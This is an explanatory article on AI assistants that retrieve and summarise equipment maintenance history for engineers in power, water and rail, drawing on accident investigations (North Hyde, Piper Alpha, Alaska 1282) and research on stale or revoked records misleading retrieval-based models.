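# AI assistants that summarise maintenance history for engineers in critical infrastructure

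## Maintenance decisions, their records and the assistant's task

An AI assistant for maintenance history is software that searches an operator's old records about a piece of equipment and summarises past decisions about it, with references to the records. Its users are engineers in critical infrastructure, which includes power stations, electricity grids, water works, railways and similar systems whose failure would quickly affect many people. These engineers often have to choose between repairing equipment, replacing it, postponing the work and letting it run. The choice depends partly on the equipment's history, which can be long. NOPSEMA's *Deferred maintenance* (2021), an article from Australia's offshore energy regulator, reports that more than half of the offshore production facilities in Australian waters were over 20 years old in 2021, and some were over 50. Few of the people who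 made the first decisions about equipment that old will still be available to ask.

### From a fault to a finished job

Nuclear power has a very thoroughly documented decision process. Water companies and railways use different titles and thresholds, but the sequence is much the same.

Suppose an operator on a routine round notices a bearing running hot on a pump that supplies cooling water to safety equipment. In a collection of good practices for maintenance managers, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes how observations of odd temperatures, noises, smells and leaks go into the maintenance system as deficiency reports. Plants have several names for this record, which a worker files after finding something wrong or unexpected. A common one is "condition report".

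The first decision, which comes quickly, is whether the pump can still do its job. US nuclear plants call this judgement an operability determination. NRC's *Operability Determinations* (2019), guidance that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote for its inspectors, sets the standard at "reasonable assurance", which is less than certainty, but the answer must be yes or no. If the answer is no and the plant's operating limits require the pump, the operator must shut the reactor down or take whatever remedial action those limits permit, according to NRC's *Operability guidance*.

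If the answer is yes, it may be conditional. The plant can adopt a compensatory measure, an interim action that stays in place until the final repair. In the example, somebody might read the bearing temperature every four hours. The conclusion that the pump can run then depends on those readings, and it would mislead an engineer who found it two years later without the condition.

Engineers meanwhile work out what to do about the bearing itself. They may want to wait for the next planned shutdown. This is a deferral if the right person approves it for a stated reason and on stated conditions. In its safety guide on nuclear maintenance, the IAEA asks plants to minimise deferrals of scheduled work and to authorise them only where plant conditions justify it and after a review of the effect on safety. NOPSEMA accepts deferrals for short periods and expects operators to assess the risk of each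 one and track them all. A job can also be late without anyone having approved a deferral. The Press and Journal's *HSE documents lay bare ‘alarming’ safety failings in North Sea* describes individual oil and gas installations with thousands of hours of safety-critical work outstanding. A backlog like that could contain approved deferrals, forgotten jobs or both, and a decision is recorded only for the deferrals.

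Staff carry out approved work under a work order, the record used to request, authorise and report one maintenance job. Under the IAEA guide, permits confirm that the pump is safe to work on, and the control room is told about the job before it starts. Afterwards staff test the pump, and a competent person who did not do the work reviews the results. Operating staff then give permission to return the pump to service. The guide also calls for a written review of the repair, and a plant that always did this well would have much less need of an assistant. The review covers which component failed, how and why it failed, what the crew did and in what state they left the equipment.

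### Who may decide what

A maintenance engineer examines a pump's fault, evaluates it and proposes what to do. In a US nuclear plant, engineering staff may prepare the determination of whether the pump is operable, but a senior reactor operator on the current shift approves it, whoever wrote it. The eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, defines a senior operator as someone licensed to manipulate the controls and to direct other licensed operators.

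The control-room crew also has authority over when work is done. According to NRC's *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, the crew on shift approves all work and every change of equipment status that can affect safe operation, and the operations department sets the priorities for maintenance. This makes sense because the crew keeps track of the whole plant, while an engineer who knows a pump's bearing well may not know that the backup pump has been taken apart.

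An approving manager answers for the organisation, and so typically decides on budgets, deferrals and how much risk to accept. The IAEA requires operators to assign these authorities but lets them choose the job titles. If safety equipment fails its acceptance criteria and the operator decides not to repair, replace or modify it, the IAEA requires the equipment to stay out of service until someone has justified the deviation and the organisation has approved the deviation.

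In this setting, a qualified engineer is someone whom the operator or the law authorises to make and sign a particular technical decision. The same person may therefore be authorised to sign one evaluation but not another.

Industries differ in who makes these decisions. The Danish Working Environment Authority's *Maintaining safe operations* (2018) lists it as a poor practice in offshore oil and gas for operations teams to decide on the integrity of equipment, which looks like the reverse of the American nuclear rule.

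This is less of a contradiction than it seems. The American shift operator holds a licence and can draw on an engineer's evaluation, while the Danish document also reports weak competence requirements in operations teams and pressure to keep producing. Still, anyone reading an old decision needs to know in what capacity the person signed, as well as their name.

British law leaves still more to the operator. The Health and Safety Executive's *Safety critical elements good repair and condition* explains that the rules on work equipment specify the result that maintenance must achieve rather than the method, and that the employer decides the nature and often the frequency of inspections. Because the employer makes these choices, an engineer can find the reasoning behind them only in the employer's files.

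### Why the reason is harder to find than the job

By the time the crew has replaced the bearing, the pump's history is spread across at least five records. The condition report describes the heat. The shift log, the operators' running diary, contains the first judgement that the pump could stay in service. An engineering evaluation contains the temperature limit and the argument for it, and the deferral contains the approval and the four-hourly readings. The work order, months later, reads "replaced bearing". The work order is the easiest to find because it is in the maintenance management system, the business software that holds equipment lists, work orders and schedules.

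A later engineer needs to know what people decided about the equipment, who decided it, why, on what evidence and on what conditions. The work order alone contains very little of this decision context.

Partly this is because work orders exist to get jobs done and paid for. The IAEA describes fields for the task, its priority, parts, labour hours and costs, and lists failure causes among the things a work order may include. In *Plant Memory*, Raj (2026) examined a month of records from a rice-processing plant and found that they included costs, quantities and materials but mostly omitted symptoms, causes and actions. The description field held up to 40 characters, as in "Parb.- Dryer elevator brg chng". One elevator had three separate orders that month, and nothing linked them as a recurring problem.

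The same complaint appears outside the rice plant, which is hardly critical infrastructure. *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (2026) covers 16,316 records with missing codes, observations scattered across entries, and action fields that may hold only a broad verb such as "repair". *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (2026) covers industrial chillers, for which staff create many work orders by hand and the researchers had to add failure codes afterwards. The researchers in all three works were building tools to clean up messy records, so they had some incentive to pick messy ones. The works do not show how common the problem is across power stations or railways.

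Under the documentation rules, the judgement that a fault was harmless can leave the least detailed record, even though a later engineer might want to reopen it. The NRC expects a formal operability determination to be detailed enough for a knowledgeable person to understand its basis. Many faults never reach that stage, because somebody decides early on that the fault doesn't affect the equipment's safety function. The plant "may or may not" formally document the basis for that earlier decision, and the surviving trace may be a log entry or a ticked box.

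Plants also discard some records. The IAEA lets them do this with records of short-term value, such as those on components they have since replaced. This is sensible, but an engineer investigating why the last three bearings failed may need those records.

The number of records is also a problem. Bradley Fox, who runs a company that sells AI to nuclear plants, puts the number of equipment issue tickets at 5,000 to 7,000 per reactor per year, the trade magazine POWER reported in 2026. At that rate, one reactor would produce 100,000 to 140,000 tickets in twenty years. The figure comes from a vendor, but even if it is far too high, there would still be too many tickets for an engineer to read. In practice, people ask a colleague who remembers, but as Raj points out, that knowledge is lost when the colleague leaves.

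### Business systems and operational technology

Most of these records are stored on office computers, well away from the machines they describe. The computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment are called operational technology. Engineers commonly describe the separation between the two with the Purdue model, which sorts an operator's systems into numbered levels, from the physical process up to the head office. The level descriptions here follow CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from cyber-security agencies in several countries. The pump is the example from above.

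| Level | What sits there | For the pump |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Sensors, and devices that act on the physical process | The temperature sensor on the bearing |
| 1 | Local controllers | The controller that starts and stops the pump |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line, including operators' screens | The temperature display and its alarm |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site, including the historian, a database of past readings | Years of bearing temperatures |
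| 4 and 5 | Business and company networks | Condition reports, work orders, approvals |

An assistant that reads maintenance history belongs at levels 4 and 5, where CISA and its partners also place most language models. It may work on data exported from the lower levels. A system at these levels can still cause harm, because a work order released at level 4 sends technicians to equipment at level 0. Software that can release work orders could therefore trigger a live operational change (any act that alters the state, settings or availability of equipment in service) without connecting to a control network.

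### What the assistant does

A large language model is an AI model trained on text to answer questions and write summaries in ordinary language. Its training data normally includes nothing about a particular pump, so the assistant uses retrieval, which finds the relevant records and gives them to the model to answer from. Developers usually build some randomness into these models, so the same question can produce different answers on different days. Retrieval also doesn't guarantee that the model will read the records correctly. Raj warns that an assistant working from a raw export of work orders can misread the abbreviations and still give a confident-sounding answer, which the engineer then has nothing to check against. Provenance, the trail from each statement back to the record and the words it came from, is therefore important.

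The assistant's task is to find earlier decisions, put them in order and cite them. For the pump, a good answer would report that the shift accepted it for continued service in March, that an engineer's evaluation set a temperature limit, and that a manager deferred the replacement until autumn on condition that readings were taken every four hours. It would add that the search found no readings after June. The engineer can open each record, and she decides what to do about the missing readings.

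Summarising maintenance history is easy to confuse with other uses of AI in maintenance. Failure prediction uses sensor data to estimate when the bearing will fail, and Fox says the nuclear industry has worked on this for 20 to 25 years. Recommendation systems propose work. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (2026) describes one that combines work orders with equipment readings to explain an asset's condition and suggest maintenance. Control systems act on the equipment directly. Ahmed Wafi of Schneider Electric, also quoted in POWER, favours starting with advice that engineers check and moving gradually to autonomous control, one control loop at a time. Engineers can use a history assistant without later moving to autonomous control.

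Recommendation is the task hardest to keep separate from summary. A summary that describes three occasions on which a hot bearing lasted until the shutdown, but omits a fourth on which it didn't, in effect advises the engineer to wait. Raj's own system openly makes recommendations, since it ranks likely causes and suggests spare-part stocks alongside the history.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether an assistant can do the narrower job safely. Accident investigations can show what happened when the reason for a decision didn't reach the person who needed it, but not that a software summary would have changed the outcome. Tests on maintenance records can count consequential errors, which are invented, omitted, outdated or misattributed points that could change an engineer's decision, but they can't show whether the engineer would have noticed them. That requires experiments with people,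 which can measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or miss what it leaves out, instead of checking. Experience in service is closer to real work, but much of it reaches the public through the companies that sell the systems. Official guidance and law establish who has to sign and which records the operator has to keep, but not whether an assistant works. Even an accurate assistant would have to fit within those duties.

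## What accident investigations show about lost maintenance information

Engineers can miss maintenance history because nobody acted on the record, because the record never reached the people who needed it, or because nobody made one. An assistant can only read records that exist, so it should help most when there is a record that the people deciding haven't seen. It should help only partly when an organisation had the information and did nothing, and hardly at all when nobody wrote anything down. Three official investigations mostly support this ranking, although in the accident that seems to suit an assistant best, the crew would have had about 15 minutes to use one.

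### North Hyde: a warning that nobody acted on

Late on 20 March 2025 a transformer caught fire at North Hyde, a substation in west London that supplied part of Heathrow Airport. More than 71,000 customers lost power and the airport closed. The government and the energy regulator, Ofgem, asked the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances Great Britain's electricity supply and demand, to find out why.

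The fire began at a bushing, an insulated connection that carries high-voltage current into a transformer. According to NESO's *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025), moisture most likely got into the bushing and caused a short circuit, and the resulting arc ignited the oil.

In July 2018, staff of the transformer's owner, National Grid Electricity Transmission, took oil samples from the bushings during basic maintenance. The sample from the bushing that later failed showed a "category 1" moisture level, the worst in the company's guidance, which treated such a reading as a sign of "an imminent fault" and called for a new bushing. The transformer should have stayed out of service until the company had replaced the bushing or put mitigating measures in place. Staff entered the reading in the company's online system, but nobody took the action that the guidance required, and the transformer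 ran for another six years and eight months.

National Grid had later chances to notice the old reading. In December 2020 it issued a clearer procedure for oil sampling, but didn't ask anyone to review old results. It also tried several times to take the transformer out of service for its next basic maintenance. Bushings can only be sampled during an outage, and NESO thinks staff could have used one to take new samples, which might have drawn attention to the old reading.

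| Planned outage | Why the maintenance did not happen |
| --- | --- |
| 4 October 2021 | National Grid gave priority to higher-risk work elsewhere |
| 10 October 2022 | A problem arose on a neighbouring transformer at North Hyde |
| 2 September 2024 | A defect at nearby Iver substation meant that the grid needed North Hyde |
| 19 May 2025 | National Grid moved the outage to November to suit its resources |

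Each of these reasons looks sensible on its own. National Grid also handled the deferral much as its policy required. From December 2022, its staff surveyed the transformer every three months, on schedule, for radio interference and abnormal heat. The last surveys, in December 2024, gave no cause for concern, and the next were due three days after the fire. Neither technique detects moisture in a bushing, although either might have detected the damage that moisture causes.

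The transformer dated from 1968 and had a health score of 12.7, which would have reassured anyone who looked it up. National Grid's scale runs from 0, for a new transformer in perfect condition, to 100, for one at the end of its life. The score excludes bushings because staff can replace them.

A correct summary would have been most useful in late 2022, when engineers were choosing the conditions for the deferral. They could have learned from it that a 2018 sample put one bushing in category 1, that the guidance called for replacement, and that a search had found neither a replacement nor any mitigating measure. An engineer who read that would very probably have required more than a heat survey.

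But somebody would have had to ask the assistant, and it would have had to search the oil results as well as the maintenance orders. National Grid plans bushing sampling separately from basic maintenance. The assistant would also have had to look for follow-up work and report that there was none, which is harder than summarising existing records.

NESO establishes that nobody took the required action in 2018 but doesn't explain why. An engineer may have seen the result and taken it for a bad sample, in which case a summary would have told her something she already knew. Or perhaps nobody with the authority to act looked at it. North Hyde would then be partly a case of a record that didn't reach the right person, and an assistant would look more useful. By 2022 the bushing had also survived four years after a test that supposedly meant a fault was imminent. A busy engineer could have read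 that as proof of a false alarm, and only a new sample would have shown whether it was.

A much simpler tool, such as a weekly list of category 1 readings with no completed action, might have done better than an assistant. The list needs no language model, and it doesn't depend on anyone thinking to ask about a particular transformer. NESO recommends something closer to this. It wants energy companies to have robust controls for following up identified problems, with regular reviews of outstanding items and particular attention to anything that relies on manual checks.

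### What has happened since the fire

Ofgem opened an enforcement investigation into National Grid on 2 July 2025, the day NESO's report came out (Ofgem, 2025). The regulator is examining whether the company breached its legal duty to maintain an efficient transmission system, or its licence obligation to have the resources to run the business properly. The case was still listed as open on 10 March 2026, and *Investigation into National Grid Electricity Transmission plc and its compliance with obligations* states that opening a case implies no finding against the company. On 11 March 2026, Ofgem announced that National Grid would pay £20 million after accepting licence failures concerning a different substation, Harker in Cumbria (Ofgem, 2026).

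Ofgem also prompted an independent audit of 20 substations, which the consultancy DNV carried out for National Grid. In *DNV Independent Asset Audit*, Cliteur, Holmes and colleagues (2025) concluded that the company's maintenance policies broadly match good practice, but found a gap directly relevant to cases like North Hyde. When an inspection or test result calls for extra work, National Grid raises a "condition-based" work order. These orders had a priority but no deadline, so DNV couldn't tell whether the work was late. DNV said that National Grid is not unusual in this. An assistant reading the same orders could report that a job was still open, but not whether it was overdue.

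Ofgem asked National Grid for target dates on these orders and firmer follow-up of deferred work in its letter of 9 March, *Independent Asset Audit on critical National Grid Electricity Transmission (NGET) substation assets* (2026). It also asked the company to remove any ambiguity from its bushing guidance about what action to take. National Grid (2026) replied two days later that it had already revised the wording and that a new asset management system would go live during the year. Neither letter connects the wording with what happened in 2018. Still, if guidance is ambiguous, an assistant that quotes it accurately passes the ambiguity on to the engineer.

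### Piper Alpha: two permits for one pump

Explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, on the night of 6 July 1988 and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, traced the first explosion to an attempt to restart a pump that was missing a safety valve (*The Public Inquiry into the Piper Alpha Disaster*, 1990).

The platform had two pumps, A and B, for condensate, a flammable liquid that separates from natural gas. On 6 July the day shift took pump A out of service for planned maintenance under a permit to work, the form that authorises a job and lists its precautions. Under a separate permit, contractors removed the pump's pressure safety valve for testing. They hadn't refitted it by early evening, so they suspended their permit until the next day. They had replaced the valve with a blank flange, a metal plate that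 closes off the end of a pipe, but the flange was not leak-tight.

Pump B stopped at about 21:45 and the night shift couldn't restart it. Without a condensate pump, the platform would soon have had to stop processing gas. The crew knew that pump A was down for maintenance and that nobody had started dismantling it, so restarting it seemed reasonable, but they didn't know about the valve. Cullen concluded that condensate escaped at the flange as they tried to restart pump A. The condensate exploded at about 22:00.

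The missing fact had been recorded on paper, but staff kept suspended permits in the safety office rather than the control room, and the permit for the pump's maintenance did not mention the one for its valve. Cullen blamed failures in communication at the shift handover and in how people operated the permit system.

The crew misunderstood the state of pump A, and needed to be told only that two permits were open and that the safety valve had been removed and not yet refitted. Of the three accidents, this is the one in which a single correct sentence would most plausibly have changed the decision, because the crew had no reason to run a pump with a hole in its pipework.

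An assistant for maintenance history might not have given the crew the information they needed, which was the state of the pump that evening. The contractors had suspended their permit only a few hours earlier. An assistant working from a copy of the records made the night before would have missed the suspension, and might have missed the permit altogether. Its answer would then have summarised its records correctly but been dangerously wrong about the pump. The crew also might not have asked, because they had about 15 minutes, were dealing with alarms, and already believed they knew why pump A was out of service.

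Cullen's recommendations on permits were mostly physical and procedural. He wanted crews to lock and tag the valves that isolate equipment under maintenance, and he wanted permits displayed where operators could see at a glance what was unavailable. A lock stops an operator from moving a valve even if they haven't asked whether the equipment is under maintenance, which an assistant doesn't do.

### Flight 1282: no record of the removal

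The third accident involved factory work on a new aircraft, which is neither maintenance nor critical infrastructure. It is useful here because investigators closely documented the record-keeping failure involved.

On 5 January 2024 a Boeing 737-9 operating as Alaska Airlines flight 1282 lost a door plug a few minutes after leaving Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an unused exit opening. The crew landed safely, and several people had minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in its 2025 final report that the four bolts meant to stop the plug from moving upwards were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

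In September 2023, workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had to replace damaged rivets beside the door plug. They couldn't reach the rivets with the plug closed, so somebody took out its bolts and opened it. Boeing's procedure required a removal record, which would have led to a job to put the bolts back and an inspection of the result. Nobody created that record. The rivet repair had its own record, which workers completed. A photograph taken on 19 September shows the plug closed again, with no bolts in the three visible positions. Insulation covers the fourth.

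The NTSB attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to give its factory staff the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow the removal procedure consistently. Investigators could not establish who had opened the plug.

An accurate summary of the aircraft's records before delivery would have described some damaged rivets, a repair and a sign-off, all of which were real. But it would have made matters slightly worse, because the history would have looked complete without mentioning the plug, and a reader could reasonably have assumed that nobody had touched it.

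The records did contain a clue, because they showed a rivet repair that was impossible without opening the plug but had no matching removal record. Software could look for such mismatches, and perhaps a language model could even infer some of them from repair manuals. But this requires working out from the aircraft's design which records ought to exist, which goes well beyond finding and citing past decisions. Even a correct alert could only have prompted someone to inspect the bolts.

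The DNV auditors, too, found their examples of missing records at National Grid by looking at the equipment. They saw corrosion, some of it bad enough that parts needed replacing. It had no corresponding work order, so they could not have learned of it by reading the work orders.

### How the ranking holds up

Flight 1282 supports the bottom of the ranking fairly well, but the top is less secure. At Piper Alpha, the people deciding clearly hadn't seen the record, but an assistant for maintenance history would have been badly placed to help because the information was only hours old and the crew had minutes. At North Hyde, the 2018 reading was four years old when engineers chose the conditions for the deferral, and they had time to search for it. They may never have seen it, though NESO doesn't establish this. If they hadn't, North Hyde is a better example than Piper Alpha of what an assistant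 could do, even though it looks like a failure to act.

Whether an assistant can help therefore depends on more than the kind of failure. It is most likely to help when the information is old, the decision is slow and somebody has a reason to ask about the history. Decisions about deferrals and replacements often meet these conditions, as in the earlier example of the hot pump bearing. Restarting equipment in the middle of a shift usually doesn't, and a current permit display and a lock are better protection there than an assistant.

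### Why accidents cannot give a rate

None of the three investigations shows how often maintenance information goes missing, because investigators examine cases that ended badly. If a company overlooks a reading and the bushing lasts until somebody replaces it for another reason, there is no inquiry, so nobody counts the lost reading. The investigations also don't show how many similar equipment failures occurred after engineers had read the whole history and made a reasonable decision.

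National Grid responded to NESO's report by pointing out that events like North Hyde are rare. Its record on fires supports this, as the last fire on one of its large transformers in normal service was in 2013. But the rarity of fires doesn't show how often staff overlook a test result, since most overlooked results may do no harm.

An audit can do better than an accident investigation because it starts from the records. Cliteur and colleagues analysed work orders and found that National Grid had completed 67 of 92 bushing oil samplings (72.8%) within the required interval. The figure was 93.8% for main tank oil, which staff can sample without an outage. These percentages measure lateness rather than lost information. More relevantly, the auditors reviewed the assets with the worst risk indicators and found no case in which human error had led to a missed intervention.

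DNV's review is reassuring about the assets it covered, but it may not have covered the kind that burned. The North Hyde transformer had a health score of 12.7 out of 100. If the indicators DNV used resemble that score, its review would not have included a similar transformer with a neglected bushing. A more direct measure would be to count how many of the category 1 readings National Grid has ever recorded led to the required action. National Grid told NESO that it was checking all its recorded oil samples in this way, and the result would be better evidence than the fire of how often the required action is missed.

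The reading that mattered seems obvious now partly because everyone knows which one to look at. Investigators start with a burnt bushing and work back to that reading, whereas an engineer in 2022 would have started with the whole file. DNV's data included more than 3,000 work orders for main-tank oil sampling alone.

For similar reasons, an investigation can't prove that a summary would have prevented the harm. At North Hyde, somebody would have had to ask for the history, and the assistant would have had to find the reading and identify the missing follow-up. The engineer would have had to believe a four-year-old warning about a transformer that was still running, and a manager would have had to keep the transformer out of service despite pressure to return it. NESO's evidence can't establish whether any of this would have happened. NESO identified only the most likely physical cause, and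 it doubts that greater certainty is possible because the fire did so much damage. Ofgem described the cause as a preventable technical fault, and it may well be right, but the fault would have been prevented by replacing the bushing, which National Grid already had a written instruction to do.

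## How an assistant assembles the history of a past decision

To help an engineer decide whether to extend a deferral, an assistant has to find the right records among thousands, work out which belong together, and separate what somebody decided from the conditions they attached. The summary can still read well if the assistant gets any of these steps wrong.

In an invented example, a plant has two cooling-water pumps, 2A and 2B, and a bearing in 2B has become noisy. The plant has put off replacing the bearing until October. On 10 March 2025 an engineer asks for the history of the planned replacement. The files contain these records, with vibration in millimetres per second (mm/s).

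| Date | Record | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 January 2024 | Condition report CR-1187 | "CWP 2B DE brg noisy", vibration 5.8 |
| 2 February 2024 | Work order 40312 | "Repl DE brg 2B clg wtr pp" |
| 14 February 2024 | Engineering evaluation EV-212 | The pump can run until the end of October if somebody reads the vibration monthly. Above 7.1, replace the bearing at once |
| 20 February 2024 | Deferral D-076 | Postpones order 40312 because there is no spare bearing. Relies on EV-212. Signed by the maintenance manager, expires 31 October 2024 |
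| March to June 2024 | Vibration readings | 5.9, 6.0, 6.2, 6.4 |
| 9 August 2024 | Shift log | "No 2 CW pp brg quiet after greasing" |
| 25 October 2024 | Deferral D-131 | Postpones order 40312 again. Reason: "see D-076". Signed by the acting maintenance manager, expires 31 October 2025 |

The plant deferred the job on a condition, stopped meeting that condition after June, and then extended the deferral by citing the first approval.

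### Finding the records that belong together

Maintenance records use several names for the same pump. A work order normally has an equipment number, which software can match against the plant's equipment register, but people write log entries in their own words. Plant Memory, the system that Raj built for a rice mill, gives each match a confidence score. A location code that appears in the register gets 0.98, a known nickname gets 0.80 or 0.85, and a nickname that could still refer to several machines gets 0.50.

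The August log entry belongs in that last group, because "No 2 CW pp" could mean 2A or 2B. The assistant should show the engineer the entry and tell her that it could refer to either pump. If it drops the entry, she loses possible evidence that the bearing has improved. If it assigns the entry to 2B without mentioning the doubt, she may be reassured by evidence about a different pump.

Abbreviations are the next obstacle. For example, "DE brg" means the drive-end bearing, the one nearest the motor. *MaintNet* (2020), which describes a library of maintenance logbooks and tools for processing them, found that many misspellings and abbreviations matched the wrong dictionary entry or none at all. A plant therefore needs its own list of abbreviations. Even a good list can mislead, since a machine's name may contain the name of a part. Plant Memory removes the machine's name before it looks for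 parts, so that an order for the "Hodi belt conv", a conveyor, isn't recorded as a broken belt.

The assistant then has to link the records. Some links are explicit, because both deferrals give the order number and D-076 names the evaluation. The condition report and the vibration readings have no order number, so the assistant can only infer their connection to the job from the pump and the dates. That inference is reasonable, but the assistant should distinguish it from the recorded links.

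A language model can also add labels that the original records lack. In *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance*, researchers at IBM had a model draft failure and maintenance codes for chillers from an international standard. They ended up with 137 codes, which were then assigned to old work orders. This makes it much easier to find every job of one kind. But a code that a model assigned years later is an interpretation, and an engineer might give it too much weight if it looks like a technician's entry.

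### What the plant decided, and until when

Once it has the records, the assistant has to extract the decision context and the decision's expiry date. For the pump, no single form has all of this. The assistant has to follow D-131 to D-076 for the reason, then D-076 to EV-212 for the condition. An assistant that reads only the latest form will find a current approval with no conditions attached.

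The assistant also has to avoid guessing at what the forms leave open. "See D-076" might mean that both the monthly readings and the reason for them still apply, or only the reason. The reason may also be out of date, because the plant had no spare bearing in February but could have received one by October. The assistant can quote the entry and point out that it doesn't answer either question.

*LC 28*, a guide for inspectors from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), states that an operator that wants to lengthen a maintenance interval needs suitable authorisation and a justification that takes account of operating experience and engineering evidence. D-131 is signed but offers very little justification of its own. In the offshore industry, the British safety regulator HSE (2025) lists repeated deferrals of preventive maintenance on safety-critical equipment among the failings behind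 "insurmountable backlogs".

An assistant can extract a maintenance record correctly and still mislead an engineer if the plant uses a term in its own way. At Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, a yearly task has a three-month grace period after its due date. PG&E's *Senate Bill 846 Independent Review Team Report*, a 2023 review required by state law, counts preventive maintenance as deferred only when it is overdue and no change request justifies the delay, so an approved postponement does not count. The reviewers found no deferred maintenance. They also describe a 2018 exercise in which the plant reviewed about 13,000 tasks and approved about 4,500 change requests, most of which altered a task or lengthened its interval. They considered those changes well managed, but an assistant that searched only for "deferred" would miss them.

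Expiry dates need particular care because the usual retrieval methods handle them badly. Many systems find records by similarity of meaning, and two deferral forms for the same job are very similar. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days", where both versions match a question about the policy almost equally well.

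Sorting documents by date is of limited help. *NuggetIndex* (2026) points out that a document from 2018 can state a fact that stays true until 2022, while a newer document can describe older events. It concludes that software needs to record the period for which each fact is valid. For example, the newest form for the pump relies on an evaluation that covered the pump only until the end of October 2024.

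Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested whether language models detect when a document no longer applies. They collected 317 real reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, such as medical advice that the authorities later withdrew. They gave models the outdated document for questions the models had answered correctly without help. Even when not told to trust the document, a Llama model changed 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model changed 37%.

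For 50 of the reversals, the researchers kept the old document and changed only the question's supposed date. The models mostly failed to adjust their answers. But if the researchers also stated when the document had stopped applying, the large Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. The large Llama model switched in 47 cases, and in all 50 when the statement was in a small table. Smaller models improved less.

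The Qwen and Llama models date from 2024, so newer ones may handle dates better. Outdated documents can still mislead newer models, though. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after being shown an outdated document. The researchers used no maintenance records, where the problem could be worse. Their models could already answer correctly without the document and so could in principle have resisted it, whereas a model has no information about pump 2B except what the assistant retrieves.

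In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) found a related weakness in software that stores facts for AI agents (models that can take actions). They loaded five such systems with a revoked policy and its replacement. Two returned both policies and ranked the revoked one first. Agents that relied on these two systems took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. A system could mark a policy as revoked, but it stored the mark separately from the text and gave the agent only the text.

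The researchers' remedy is a filter that withholds revoked records. For maintenance history, this would withhold too much, because the expired approval is part of what the engineer asked about. It would be better for ordinary software to compare the expiry date with today's date and add the result to the text the model reads, for instance "D-076 expired on 31 October 2024".

### Gaps and conflicts

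The North Hyde case showed that an assistant may have to notice follow-up work that never happened. This is easier when somebody wrote down a condition, because software can check the records against it. EV-212 called for monthly readings, so there should have been twelve between March 2024 and February 2025, but the files contain only four. Once the assistant has extracted the condition, counting the missing readings takes only date arithmetic, which ordinary software does more reliably than a language model.

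The missing readings are harder to interpret. Perhaps nobody took them, or perhaps technicians switched to a handheld instrument whose data go to a contractor. The assistant can report only that it found no readings. Since it has no record to cite for this, it should instead name the systems it searched and the date of its copy of their data.

ONR expects signed maintenance records to include outstanding tasks as well as completed work. This would help a later reader, but a technician who forgets to take a reading is unlikely to record it as outstanding.

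The records also seem to conflict. Vibration rose from March to June, but the August log describes a quiet bearing after greasing. Both records could be accurate, or the log could refer to the other pump. A model asked for a smooth summary may include only the entry that fits the rest of its account. It should quote both entries in date order.

Sorting records by date can mislead because staff edit them later. If somebody added a condition to D-076 in May, the manager who signed it in February never saw that condition. Plant Memory uses the newest file when the same order appears in several exports. This is sensible for working out which bearing failed, but an account of what a manager approved should use the version the manager signed.

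### Two true summaries

An assistant could give the engineer this answer:

> Bearing replacement, pump 2B: deferral approved (D-131).

It could also give her this one:

> Order 40312, to replace the drive-end bearing of pump 2B, is still open. The maintenance manager deferred it on 20 February 2024 because there was no spare bearing (D-076). That approval, which expired on 31 October 2024, relied on an evaluation that required monthly vibration readings and immediate replacement above 7.1 mm/s (EV-212). Vibration rose from 5.9 mm/s in March to 6.4 mm/s in June 2024. A search of the vibration database and the work orders, copied on 9 March 2025, found no reading for the following eight months. On 25 October 2024 the acting maintenance manager extended the deferral to 31 October 2025 (D-131). The reason on the form is "see D-076", with no new evaluation cited and no indication of whether the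 monthly readings still apply. A shift log of 9 August 2024 describes a bearing on a "No 2" pump, which could be 2A or 2B, as quiet after greasing.

The short answer is true and correctly cited, but it is misleading because it suggests that somebody has considered the risk of running the pump until October 2025. The only engineering argument on file covered the period to October 2024, and it depended on readings that stop in June.

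The longer answer lets the engineer do her own calculations. Vibration was rising by about 0.2 a month in early summer, and at that rate it would have passed 7.1 in October, the month of the extension. Four readings are too few to establish a trend, and the greasing may have helped. She might well ask for a new reading before doing anything else, although the summary contains no such advice.

An engineer reviewing thirty pumps before an outage will skim, so a long summary that doesn't mention the missing readings until its fourth paragraph could be nearly as bad as the short one. A single line for each pump, such as "deferral extended, no readings since June 2024, no new evaluation", might be better, with a link to the full account.

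Each statement in the account should link to the exact words that support it. Few people will search a forty-page evaluation to check one number, so the citation should include the record, its version, the field or page, and the original wording. It should also show whether a person wrote the statement, a rule extracted it or a model inferred it.

### How Plant Memory keeps track of evidence

Raj's Plant Memory (October 2026) follows much of this design. The system stores each thing it reads from a work order as a separate fact, for example that an order involved bearing wear. It also stores the fact's source field, the exact words, the extraction method and a confidence between 0 and 1. Each fact starts as "proposed". A reviewer can correct it and mark it verified or rejected, and the system records the reviewer's name and the time.

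Nobody can edit the original rows. When the mill uploads new records, the software rebuilds the facts but keeps each earlier verification decision if the extracted value hasn't changed. In the pump example, an engineer who had confirmed the condition in EV-212 wouldn't need to confirm it again the following year.

The assistant reads most of the records using fixed rules. It checks the structured columns first, then technicians' remarks, the short description and the list of parts issued. It accepts a cause only from the cause column or the remarks, because a word like "stone" in the short description usually names a component. A component named in the text gets a confidence of 0.92 if it also appears in the parts list and 0.75 if it doesn't.

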